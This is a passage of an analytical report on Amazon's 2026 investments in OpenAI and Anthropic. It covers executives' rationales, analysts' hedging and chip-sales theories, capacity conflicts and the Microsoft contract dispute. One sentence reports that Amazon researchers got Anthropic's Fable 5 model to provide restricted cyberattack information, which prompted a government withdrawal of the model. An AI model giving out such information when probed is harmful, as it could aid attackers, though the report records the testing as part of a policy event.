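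| Instrument | Class N common stock and convertible notes | Series C preferred stock |
| Votes | None, except where the law requires them | Probably, but unconfirmed |
| Stake | 14.6% as filed; 23.6% if Amazon could convert all its notes | Between 5% and 6% (estimate) |
| Cloud commitment to AWS | At least $110 billion over ten years | $138 billion under two contracts of seven and eight years |
| Trainium capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts |

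## Amazon's explanation: customers will use several models

Amazon's executives say that both labs will succeed, that customers will want models from both, and that AWS should therefore sell both. Jassy has mostly made the financial case for owning the shares. Matt Garman, who has run AWS since 2024, talks more about what customers want to buy.

### Jassy's case for the investments

Jassy and Altman appeared together on television on the morning of the February deal. In the transcript published by CNBC (2026), Jassy said that AI was still at an early stage and that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners". He thought Amazon could help it succeed, because AWS customers could use OpenAI's products through Bedrock and OpenAI could run its models more cheaply on Trainium. He expected the shares to earn Amazon a good return over a long period.

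Jassy said Trainium had 30 to 40 percent better "price performance", while Altman described the chip as 30 to 40 percent less expensive. Altman's figure implies a larger saving, because a chip that does 40 percent more work per dollar makes a given job only about 29 percent cheaper (1 − 1/1.4). Neither man named the chips he was comparing it with. Even the smaller saving would matter to OpenAI, which had just agreed to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity.

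The interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, then asked whether the deal changed Amazon's relationship with Anthropic. Jassy said it was still very strong. He cited the many AWS customers using Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic's training of its next model on Trainium, and Amazon's significant investment in the company. Anthropic had "always had multiple partners", he added, "and we do too". He did not discuss what Amazon would do if OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the same scarce computing capacity.

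In October, on a podcast hosted by the investor Ben Horowitz, Jassy answered a more direct question about the two investments. Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a condensed Chinese version of the conversation, gives three reasons. Jassy believed that AI was a profound change for industry. He expected that no single company would monopolise AI models and that both labs would be long-term winners. He also said that Amazon's investments had to be based on close technical cooperation.

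Amazon's announcement called the OpenAI investment part of a "multi-year strategic partnership", and nobody used the word "hedge" in the CNBC interview. This wording fits Jassy's stated belief that both labs will do well, since a hedge is an investment that should gain value if another loses it.

Jassy made a broader case for spending on AI in his annual letter to shareholders in April. He wrote that, at least for Amazon, AI was not over-hyped, was not a bubble and would bring attractive returns. Quartz (2026) reported that he defended the plan to spend about $200 billion in 2026 by pointing to commitments from customers and saying Amazon was not acting "on a hunch". He had already told CNBC that the OpenAI deal was a good example of the demand behind that plan. Jassy therefore treats OpenAI both as an investment that should pay off in its own right and as a customer that justifies new data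 centres.

### Why Amazon expects customers to mix models

On Amazon's earnings call on 29 October 2026, Jassy said that six to eight models could handle at least 95 percent of workloads within two to three years (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Some would be better at reasoning, coding or visual tasks, and others would be faster or cheaper. He expected most customers to use several models, and many to combine them in the same application. An insurer, for example, could use a cheap, fast model to sort incoming claims and a more capable one to examine the difficult cases.

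Ruba Borno, who manages AWS's relations with companies that resell its services, made a similar argument that month. *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) quotes her as saying that Bedrock offered more than a hundred models and that "there isn't one model to rule them all". She said some customers wanted speed and others wanted low cost, depending on the type of work.

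Jassy cited TensorFlow and PyTorch, two free software toolkits for building AI models, as a precedent. People expected Google's TensorFlow to dominate, but PyTorch is now much bigger. He concluded that people always assume, wrongly, that the early leader will be the only product anyone uses.

The example is good evidence that an early lead can disappear, but weaker evidence that customers will divide their work among several products, because PyTorch largely replaced TensorFlow. If AI models followed the same pattern, one lab might overtake another. Amazon would then have a reason to own shares in more than one lab, because it could not be sure which lab would win. That reason is much closer to hedging than Jassy's other statements are.

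If Jassy's 95 percent forecast meant that each of the six to eight models could do nearly all the work, customers could switch whenever a competitor cut its price, and the labs would struggle to charge much. AWS would do well because it could sell whichever model a customer preferred, but lower profits at the labs would tend to reduce the value of Amazon's stakes in them. Jassy could still be right about both the models and the investments if total demand grows enough to support several very profitable labs, or if OpenAI and Anthropic keep a lead in the most valuable work.

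In an April interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, Altman said he was somewhat surprised by how much of the market wanted the most capable models available. Garman took this as a sign that the market was still at an early stage. Over time he expected "a mix of models", with small, cheap ones doing some jobs and very large ones used on problems such as curing cancer. If Altman is right about current demand, customers today care more about access to the few strongest models than about a catalogue of a hundred.

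Amazon does not make any of the leading models itself. Peter DeSantis, who leads its AI work, said in June that its models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). He hoped to close the gap within a year.

Amazon can make money from those models beyond what it charges for using them. Jassy told investors that customers who keep their data and applications on AWS tend to run AI models close to that data, and then buy more storage, networking and computing. He predicted that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, a core AWS business that rents out virtual servers. By this reasoning, Amazon cares less about which model customers choose than about whether they run it on AWS.

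### Garman's argument about partners and competitors

Garman defended the two investments at the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026. According to Digital Today, a Korean news site that cited TechCrunch's report, he said that AWS had from the beginning worked with companies it also competed against. He explained that AWS could not develop every service itself, so it needed partners, some of which sold similar products. *AWS CEO says investing billions in both Anthropic and OpenAI* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that he gave the example of Oracle, which sells its databases on AWS although AWS has its own.

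The Oracle example shows that a cloud company can sell a competitor's product for years without driving away the competitor or the customers. But AWS did not need a large stake in Oracle to sell its databases. Garman's comparison therefore supports selling Claude and OpenAI's models side by side, but does little to explain why Amazon should invest in the companies that make them.

Garman also argued that Microsoft's cloud, unlike AWS, already offered both labs' main models, so a company that wanted to use both through one cloud provider had a reason to choose Microsoft, AWS's largest competitor. The newsletter Shopifreaks reports that Garman presented the OpenAI investment as nearly unavoidable for this reason, but its summary is second-hand and the emphasis may not be his.

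Garman had told CMSWire at AWS's annual conference in late 2024 that he was willing to work with OpenAI. Amazon had recently promised Anthropic its second $4 billion, and AWS was already selling models from several developers through Bedrock. The idea that customers want a choice of models is therefore older than the OpenAI investment, and Amazon did not invent it in 2026 to justify owning shares in two competitors.

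### OpenAI's main models reach Bedrock

AWS began offering OpenAI's main models on 28 April 2026, two months after Amazon agreed to invest. It started with a preview of GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was to follow soon, according to *How Amazon got OpenAI back* (Heath, 2026). Customers could also use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Businesses could now use AWS to build the models into their own products, alongside Claude and Meta's Llama models, according to *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon* (Oreskovic, 2026). Garman would not disclose the financial terms, but said they included a revenue share.

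The launch depended on a change that Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the day before. Under their amended agreement, OpenAI could offer all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner, and new products would generally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

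Stratechery had interviewed Garman and Altman the previous Friday, when the old restrictions still applied. The two men were promoting Bedrock Managed Agents, which appears to be a new name for the Stateful Runtime Environment, the system for AI agents that the companies had announced in February. Altman used the old name during the interview. By the time the product launched, AWS could also sell direct access to OpenAI's models.

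Stratechery attributed Microsoft's concession largely to what business customers wanted. Many companies cared most about using AI models on the cloud they already had. Anthropic benefited because its models were available on several clouds, while OpenAI lost potential customers who did not want to move to Azure. Microsoft's exclusive rights were therefore reducing the value of its own large stake in OpenAI. This strongly supports Garman's view of the market, since Microsoft gave up a valuable advantage partly because customers would not change clouds to get a particular model.

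Both men agreed with Stratechery's suggestion that the partnership simply met this demand, although they hoped the new agent product would prove more important. Garman told Heath that the main aim was to get OpenAI's technology "in the hands of AWS customers". He said the partnership had been under way for six to nine months, so it began between late July and late October 2025.

Some AWS customers were using OpenAI's models well before April. Garman told Stratechery that start-ups commonly ran their ordinary computing on AWS and sent requests directly to OpenAI. Even customers of AgentCore, AWS's tools for building agents, did this. The arrival of the models on Bedrock made it easier to combine AWS with OpenAI, particularly for banks, hospitals and other cautious organisations that want AI to work within the security controls they already have on AWS.

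### How much Bedrock has grown

Jassy said in October that Bedrock customers processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually charge by the token. Spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, rose nearly sevenfold. Jassy called Bedrock the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history.

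These figures are good evidence that businesses want to use AI models through AWS, but none shows how many customers use more than one developer's models. Token use could rise 17-fold if every customer used only Claude but used it far more, which is quite plausible because an AI agent may call a model many times to finish one task. OpenAI's main models were also on Bedrock throughout the third quarter of 2026 but not a year earlier, so some of the growth may have come from customers who moved existing OpenAI work to AWS.

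A better test would be the share of Bedrock customers who regularly pay for models from at least two developers, and how much of their spending goes to the second. A company that does 98 percent of its work with Claude and occasionally tries another model technically uses several models, but it gives AWS little reason to spend billions of dollars securing a second supplier.

Jassy's forecast that customers will mix models also depends largely on companies that have barely begun to use AI in their main systems. On Horowitz's podcast, he compared demand for AI to a dumbbell. At one end, a few labs and very popular applications use enormous amounts of computing. At the other, many businesses use AI for fairly simple tasks such as customer service and fraud detection. The largest group of potential uses lies in the middle, in the systems that companies rely on to run their operations. According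 to Huxiu, he thinks most of these systems do not yet use AI models substantially. He expects many to do so over the next five to seven years if the cost of running models falls by roughly a factor of ten.

### Why Amazon bought shares as well

Even if customers use several models, Amazon does not need to own shares in the companies that make them. AWS sells Meta's Llama models without having bought a stake in Meta. It also won OpenAI's $38 billion computing contract in 2025 without buying any shares.

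Amazon seems to have received more than shares for its investment. OpenAI and Amazon announced the investment at the same time as the Trainium order, AWS's right to distribute Frontier and the plan for a joint agent product. The 2025 contract had given AWS none of these. The investment may have helped Amazon get them, although OpenAI could have had other reasons to agree, including the computing capacity.

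The terms and timing of the payments are firmer evidence of a connection. Amazon had to pay the last $35 billion only if the collaboration agreement stayed in force, and the Financial Times linked the full payment to the same change in Microsoft's contract that let AWS sell OpenAI's main models. Similarly, Amazon's financing facility for Anthropic grows as Amazon delivers computing capacity.

Jassy has not consistently described the connection between Amazon's investment and OpenAI's chip order. When Sorkin asked him in February about a supplier investing in its own customer, he said of the two, "I see them as different." He argued that OpenAI would not use Trainium if the chip were not attractive, and that Amazon was investing because it expected OpenAI to succeed. By October, he was citing technical cooperation as one of the conditions for investing.

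His February answer makes the multi-model argument largely unnecessary, since an expected profit would be reason enough to buy the shares. The October answer fits the contracts better and explains why a cloud company would invest in the labs whose models it sells. But if Amazon's investment helped secure the Trainium order, the order is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have chosen the chip on its merits.

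## Analysts' explanations: insurance, chip sales and market access

Few outside analysts dispute that businesses use more than one AI model. *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic's Frontier Model* (Patience, 2026) reports that organisations used models from 3.3 providers on average, based on a survey the research firm Futurum published in March 2026. Analysts disagree about why Amazon needed to own shares in two of those providers. Some see the investments as insurance. Others think Amazon was paying for chip orders, for access to OpenAI's products, or for a chance to profit from two stock market listings.

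### Insurance against falling behind

On 2 March 2026 the technology writer M.G. Siegler described the large technology companies' stakes in AI labs as "clear hedges" on their own AI work. He added in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026) that the companies were also trying to counter each other's deals. In another essay, *Big Tech's Big Hedge with Big AI*, he wrote that the stakes protect the technology companies if the AI labs "take over the world".

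Before Amazon announced the OpenAI deal, Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, said that such an investment would signal a "lack of confidence" in Amazon's own Nova models, as ITPro's *Amazon's rumored OpenAI investment points to a "lack of confidence"* reported. The talks give his view some support, since The Information reported on 4 February that Amazon might require OpenAI to assign its own researchers and engineers to build customised models for Amazon's products. DeSantis's admission in June that Amazon's models had not been at the frontier also supports it.

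Amazon also faced the risk that a lab it depended on would fall behind. In early 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith, discussing OpenAI in Noahpinion, pointed out that early leaders often lose, as Yahoo did on the internet and Nokia and BlackBerry in smartphones. The same could happen to Anthropic. When Amazon announced the deal, Tom's Hardware observed that backing both labs let Amazon supply the industry's infrastructure whichever lab's models lasted.

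### Orders for Trainium

Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, gave the chip-sales explanation in December 2025, when Amazon was reportedly considering investing at least $10 billion in OpenAI. Roytburg (2025), in *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game*, reports his view that Amazon would be buying a guaranteed customer for its new data centres. OpenAI's use of Amazon's Trainium chip would also be "a huge validation", since many buyers doubted the chip. Sag thought Anthropic's use of it was less likely to persuade those buyers, because Anthropic had worked with Amazon largely because it could not get the chips it wanted from Nvidia.

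OpenAI may have been short of chips too. In Axios' *Amazon deal with OpenAI shakes up AI landscape* (2026), John Belton of the investment firm Gabelli Funds said that the labs would to some extent "take whatever they can get" because demand far exceeded supply. If he is right, OpenAI's order is good evidence that Trainium works and is available, but weak evidence that OpenAI prefers it to Nvidia's chips.

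OpenAI kept Nvidia as a supplier. In *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension*, an analysis for ABI Research, Belkhit (2026) notes that OpenAI also committed to five gigawatts of Nvidia capacity around the time of the funding round. Trainium's two gigawatts were therefore less than a third of the new capacity. Belkhit saw the Trainium order as part of a wider move by cloud companies towards their own chips, and thought the market had room for both kinds.

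Charles Fitzgerald, a cloud infrastructure investor who used to work at Microsoft, doubted that Amazon was buying the right business. He told Roytburg that "training clusters are the worst business", because they are expensive, run intensively for a short time and become obsolete when Nvidia releases better chips. He expected Microsoft to keep the steadier work of running ChatGPT.

The February agreement partly addressed this objection. Amazon said the Trainium capacity would support Frontier and the Stateful Runtime Environment, which customers use every day, as well as "other advanced workloads". Fitzgerald also suggested judging OpenAI's original $38 billion contract by how much of it has become AWS revenue after two years, which would be at the end of 2027.

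The chip explanation fits Anthropic better, because Anthropic agreed to use up to five gigawatts of Trainium. In another Futurum analysis, *Is Anthropic's $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain*, Burke (2026) argued in April that the agreement tied the lab to one cloud provider's future chips for a decade. The investment bank TD Cowen repeated its "buy" rating on Amazon and its $300 price target after the agreement, according to AllMind.

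### Access to OpenAI's products

GeekWire explained the February deal mainly by the loosening of Microsoft's exclusive rights, and concluded that the largest companies were now "playing all sides".

Belkhit thought that AWS had an advantage competitors would struggle to copy, because it was the only cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier. OpenAI had recruited consultancies such as McKinsey and Accenture to help large companies adopt AI agents, and AWS could profit as those companies adopted them. But Belkhit warned that businesses would worry about the agents' security, and that AWS would have to teach customers what the new products could do.

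On the day of the announcement, the technology writer and investor Om Malik argued in *Amazon & The Cost of (AI) Lateness* (2026) that Amazon had got very little: no exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, no revenue share and no primary access to its API. Much of this criticism was out of date within two months. By the end of April, AWS was selling OpenAI's main models under terms that Garman said included a revenue share.

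The timing of Amazon's later payments also supports the market-access explanation. The Financial Times linked this timing to OpenAI's new contract with Microsoft, which had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon deal, according to 张's summary. The Trainium order and the wish for insurance explain the timing less well, since both already existed in February.

However, the new contract let Amazon's competitors seek the same models without investing $50 billion. Amazon may have paid partly to get the models early. Its February deal probably gave OpenAI a stronger reason to reopen the contract.

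### A bet on two stock market listings

The simplest explanation is that Amazon expected to make money when the labs went public. A week before Anthropic priced its shares, *Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall* (Ehsan, 11 November 2026) treated the two companies' stakes mainly as investments about to pay off. OpenAI's listing was still to come.

Amazon bought its OpenAI shares much later and at a much higher price. Malik compared what different investors had paid for each percentage point of ownership:

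| Investment | Amount paid | Stake in Malik's calculation | Price per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.8 billion | 27% | about $0.5 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion | 7.8% | about $1 billion |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $50 billion | about 6% | about $8.3 billion |

Siegler thought Malik's figure for the Anthropic stake was too low, and estimated from an Amazon filing that the stake was about 22 percent in early 2025. A larger stake would make the OpenAI shares look even more expensive by comparison.

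But this comparison mostly measures how early each company invested. At the $840 billion valuation Malik used, one percent of OpenAI would cost any investor about $8.4 billion. Microsoft paid less because it invested when OpenAI was far smaller and more likely to fail. Amazon can still make a good profit if OpenAI's value keeps rising, though it is very unlikely to match Microsoft's return.

Amazon could have waited and paid OpenAI later at a fixed price, so the hope of profit does not explain why it paid early. Amazon probably also wanted something else, most likely access to OpenAI's models.

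### What the two stakes protect against

Strictly speaking, a hedge has to gain when something else loses, like an airline's contract that pays out when the price of oil rises.

Siegler's use of the word fits this definition. If customers choose Claude or ChatGPT over Nova, Amazon's own models lose business, but its stakes in the labs should rise in value. The two stakes also partly hedge each other, because one lab can win customers from the other, but they do not protect Amazon against a fall in demand for AI as a whole.

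A simple example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose Amazon has $100 billion of shares in AI labs, and cloud contracts with the same labs that it expects to produce profits worth $40 billion. It can have all of this with OpenAI, or split it equally between OpenAI and Anthropic. Three things might then happen:

- **One lab wins.** The winner's shares double in value and its cloud contract becomes worth 50 percent more. The loser's shares fall by 80 percent and its contract by half.
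- **The other lab wins.** The same changes apply the other way round.
- **Spending on AI falls across the board.** Both labs' shares fall by 70 percent and their cloud contracts by 75 percent.

| Outcome | Everything with OpenAI | Split between the two labs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | $140 billion | $140 billion |
| OpenAI wins | $260 billion | $150 billion |
| Anthropic wins | $40 billion | $150 billion |
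| AI spending falls | $40 billion | $40 billion |

By splitting its money, Amazon gives up $110 billion if OpenAI wins and saves $110 billion if Anthropic wins. The split doesn't help if spending falls, because the shares and contracts lose value together. To protect itself against that, Amazon would need a different kind of investment, such as a contract that pays out when AI companies' shares fall.

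Investors treated the two labs as different risks in early 2026. Axios reported that companies with ties to OpenAI had seen more pressure on their share prices that year than companies with ties to Anthropic, because of doubts about whether OpenAI could meet its obligations. Holding stakes in both labs therefore gave Amazon some protection.

Amazon's real holdings are less evenly balanced than those in the example, so its OpenAI stake would probably offset only part of a large loss on Anthropic. Its Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion at the listing price, and it paid $50 billion for its OpenAI shares. If the Anthropic shares fell by 90 percent, Amazon would lose about $145 billion. To make up for that, the OpenAI shares would have to rise to almost four times their purchase price, which would value OpenAI at about $3.3 trillion.

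The danger of a shared loss is also greater because both labs are large AWS customers. *Amazon und die KI-Wette*, a German financial article from August 2026, warned that much of Amazon's AI growth depended on a few outside partners such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models

In June 2026, US export controls gave AWS customers a chance to see the value of a second supplier. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a more restricted version of Mythos 5 and its most capable model for general use. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

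The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Jassy had raised concerns with officials the day before, after Amazon researchers got Fable to provide restricted information about cyberattacks.

AWS then revoked access to both models for all users in every region. In a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told customers that every other model still worked, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Customers therefore did not need a second supplier just to keep working.

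OpenAI's models gave them another choice. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had become generally available on Bedrock on 1 June. Customers could use it under their existing AWS security controls and at the price OpenAI charged directly. On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal, AWS added the model to its Northern Virginia region.

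The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* reported that Fable had beaten GPT-5.5 by double-digit margins on coding tests, but called GPT-5.5 the best option still available. According to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5.6 at the end of June, but only to a small group of partners that the US government had approved. In July, the software developer Simon Willison judged that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was clearly in the same class as Fable. Anthropic had already restored Fable on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its order.

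The restrictions on GPT-5.6 also show that the two suppliers share a risk, since both are American companies and the US government can restrict their most capable models. Patience had warned on 15 June that changing providers might not remove this risk, because the concern about cyberattacks could apply to any new frontier model. He thought the episode strengthened the case for open-weight models, which a company can keep running on its own computers, although many companies would find that difficult.

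AWS did not say in its notice how many customers were affected, and Patience reported no measurable move to OpenAI. Customers benefited from having an alternative, but neither source shows that many of them used it. A second supplier would have helped much more if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models.

The withdrawal does not seem to have done lasting damage to Amazon's investment either. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central estimate of Anthropic's future revenue unchanged at $93 billion a year, partly because Anthropic's fast-growing coding product ran on models that the order did not cover. The low end of its range for Anthropic's value soon after listing did fall from $750 billion to $627 billion, but rose to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order.

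### How investors reacted

Amazon's shares rose 1 percent on 27 February, the day it announced the OpenAI investment. Microsoft's fell 2 percent and Nvidia's 4 percent, according to Axios. These movements fit the idea that Amazon was gaining cloud and chip business at the others' expense, but they were small and other news could have affected them.

Amazon's shares had already fallen about 8 percent that year. Tom's Hardware linked the fall to doubts about how long Amazon's roughly $200 billion of capital spending would take to pay off. These doubts were separate from concern about the price of the OpenAI stake, but the two overlapped because Jassy had included OpenAI's expected demand in the spending plan.

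Belton, one of the more sceptical investors, told Axios that the market now saw OpenAI as a "lurking risk", and that Microsoft might benefit from limiting its ties to the company because nobody knew how long OpenAI could remain a good customer. The same concern applies to Amazon, which had just taken on more of OpenAI's business. Wells Fargo was more optimistic about Amazon. Barchart reported after the April agreement with Anthropic that the bank had raised its price target from $304 to $305, citing faster AWS growth and better free cash flow rather than the value of the stakes.

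Amazon's shares rose sharply after it published its second-quarter results at the end of July. *Amazon postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global by Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), attributed the rise to AWS growth and how far earnings exceeded expectations. AWS revenue grew 36.8 percent, its fastest growth in 18 quarters, and investors seemed willing to accept a higher capital spending forecast of about $220 billion.

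The Anthropic gain made Amazon's earnings look better than its underlying business. After the results, analysts raised their forecasts for Amazon's 2026 earnings per share by 42.2 percent, but for its operating income by only 5 percent. S&P Global's analysis does not give the final payment to OpenAI, which Amazon disclosed at about the same time, as a reason for the rise.

Amazon's shares initially fell 5 percent in after-hours trading on 29 October, although AWS revenue had grown even faster, by 39.3 percent. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) cites the cost of AI data centres and weak advertising growth. Amazon's profit and its forecast for the next quarter also disappointed analysts. The Anthropic stake contributed indirectly, because Amazon had no gain to match the one it recorded a year earlier.

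## Whether Amazon can treat two rivals fairly

Amazon supplies chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, sells both labs' models, owns shares in both, and makes AI products that compete with theirs. It could use these roles to help one lab against the other, or itself against both. By early December 2026 nobody had publicly documented a case of Amazon favouring one lab over the other. There is evidence of shortages, friction and some unequal treatment, but most of the concern is about what Amazon could do.

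### Garman's promise and the objection to it

Garman defended the two investments at the HumanX conference in April, saying that AWS has kept to a principle of "not giving ourselves an unfair advantage" where its services compete with a partner's, Digital Today reported. Later that month he told Stratechery that AWS had ended up neutral "a little bit on purpose". In his view, AWS succeeds when its partners do, so customers should be free to pick the best product, whoever made it. In October Haranas reported that AWS planned to keep working closely with both labs.

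Garman's principle is about AWS's products and those of its partners, but it does not cover how AWS treats one partner compared with another, which is the harder problem when the partners are OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether AWS keeps to the principle, because the contracts on chips and prices are largely confidential. The neutrality is more limited for basic infrastructure such as storage, where Garman said AWS relies heavily on its own products and offers fewer alternatives.

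Anthropic's prospectus described its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic warned that the three companies might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". Critics describe the three as Anthropic's funders, landlords and competitors at once, writes 張 (2026), in *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀*.

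A prospectus has to list risks that may never happen, so Anthropic was not accusing Amazon of anything. Anthropic presented the same partnerships as a strength, because the cloud companies' sales forces reach customers it could not easily reach alone. But it knows what its contracts contain and still thought the conflict serious enough to warn investors about.

### Who gets the chips

Anthropic has secured up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and OpenAI has committed to use about two. AWS added 3.8 gigawatts for all its customers in the year to autumn 2025. At that pace, the combined seven gigawatts would take almost two years to build. Both labs will also want Trainium3 chips. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists Trainium2 and Trainium3 in Anthropic's allocation, while OpenAI is to use Trainium3 and Trainium4.

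Anthropic's five gigawatts is a ceiling, while OpenAI's two gigawatts is a purchase commitment, and Anthropic started working on Trainium years before OpenAI did, so Anthropic's larger figure does not show that Amazon prefers it. OpenAI has promised AWS more money, about $18 billion a year while its two contracts overlap, compared with Anthropic's minimum of about $11 billion. Amazon's shareholdings, however, give it more reason to favor Anthropic, because its Anthropic stake is worth about three times what it paid for its OpenAI shares.

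Openly breaking its promises to either lab would hurt Amazon. Anthropic can end its AWS agreement if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic also pays its suppliers only as they deliver capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so a delay costs Amazon revenue.

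Smaller decisions would be harder to detect, such as finishing one lab's building first or sending the best engineers to fix one lab's faulty chips. A three-month delay to one gigawatt of computing capacity could cost Anthropic roughly $3 billion in sales. That much capacity costs about $1.5 billion for three months at the rate in OpenAI's contract, and by Forlini's figures, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter. The estimate assumes that ratio would hold.

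Anthropic was short of computing capacity in 2026. In October the Wall Street Journal obtained a draft of its prospectus and reported that it was struggling to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). The shortage also affected customers. Patience cites a November survey by Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Google's Gemini.

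Demand alone could explain much of this. *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in a single quarter, to $16.8 billion. Data centres take far longer than a quarter to build. OpenAI is unlikely to have taken much Trainium capacity from Anthropic in 2026, since its own use was not due to ramp up until 2027, but it could have competed with Anthropic for Nvidia chips, electricity and space in AWS data centres. Evidence of favouritism would have to show that AWS had suitable capacity ready and gave it to OpenAI, or to Amazon's own teams, when Anthropic had a better claim to it. From 2027 both labs will be expanding on Trainium, so Amazon will have to decide who gets capacity much more often.

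### What Amazon can learn about each lab

A cloud supplier can learn a lot about a lab without looking at its models. Large orders for capacity suggest when the lab plans to train a new model, and daily use shows how quickly its business is growing. Amazon could use this information to time its own product releases or bargain harder over prices. Owning shares in the labs would give Amazon another reason to want the information, but it gets most of it as their supplier.

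The Trainium work creates a subtler problem. If improvements that Anthropic's engineers helped make go into the chip's design or its standard software, OpenAI benefits too. Anthropic would then have helped its main competitor run models more cheaply, even if nobody leaked a secret.

AWS is also an intermediary between the labs and many of their customers. Garman told Stratechery that customers' data stays inside their own private section of AWS when they use the agent service AWS runs with OpenAI. Customers call AWS when something goes wrong, and AWS brings in OpenAI when it needs help. AWS could therefore know more than OpenAI about who uses OpenAI's models on AWS and what they find difficult.

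No public evidence shows that Amazon has passed one lab's confidential information to the other or used it in its own models. Jassy's warning to US officials about Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 did not depend on confidential access, because Amazon's researchers had tested the model after its general release. The withdrawal that followed harmed Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that Amazon favoured OpenAI, because Amazon lost a product it was selling and put its larger investment at risk.

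### The dispute with Microsoft

AWS could not treat the two labs' models alike while Microsoft's contract kept OpenAI's main models off Bedrock. The restriction on APIs had an exception, which 3DTested quotes as "non-API products may be served on any cloud provider". Amazon and OpenAI based much of their February deal on that exception.

They relied on the distinction between "stateless" and "stateful" services. According to 3DTested, a chatbot that seems to remember a conversation is usually stateless and has to process the whole conversation again with every new question.

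Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. With stateless access, the shop's software has to store each case and send the details to the model whenever it needs a decision. A stateful service stores the case for the shop, so the agent can wait three days for a customer's photograph of a broken lamp and then carry on where it stopped.

Stateful agents do differ from stateless model access, but that difference did not settle what the contract allowed. A stateful agent still has to call an OpenAI model for each reasoning step, and those calls look much like the stateless access that only Microsoft could sell. Amazon and OpenAI could describe the service as a new product that includes a model, while Microsoft could describe it as API access with added storage.

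Reports also conflicted over where Frontier would run. GeekWire reported that it would stay on Azure, but *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article that discloses Andrew Ng's seat on Amazon's board, reported that customers who bought it through Amazon would use it on Bedrock. Running it on Bedrock would have been much harder to reconcile with Microsoft's rights.

Microsoft's joint statement with OpenAI on 27 February described collaborations like the Amazon one as "always contemplated under our agreements". Less than three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it," an unnamed Microsoft insider told the newspaper, as quoted by TechSpot.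 Microsoft executives reportedly thought the AWS arrangement was unworkable, according to Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026).

Microsoft may have been less certain of its case than the threat implied. *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the company believed the deal might break the "spirit, if not the letter" of its contract, which suggests it was unsure that the deal broke the contract's actual terms. These accounts all rely on the Financial Times' anonymous sources, and people at Microsoft had a reason to make a lawsuit sound likely if they expected to renegotiate.

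The companies settled the matter without going to court. The April amendment allowed OpenAI to offer its products on any cloud, and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* presented it as a way to simplify the relationship. Stratechery's author had heard that an announcement was coming and wondered whether it would be a lawsuit.

In return for giving up its exclusive rights, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, although OpenAI still pays Microsoft. OpenAI also gave up the AGI clause, so Microsoft keeps its licence for the full term even if OpenAI achieves AGI. Stratechery took OpenAI's willingness to forgo income from Azure as a sign of how much OpenAI hoped to earn on AWS.

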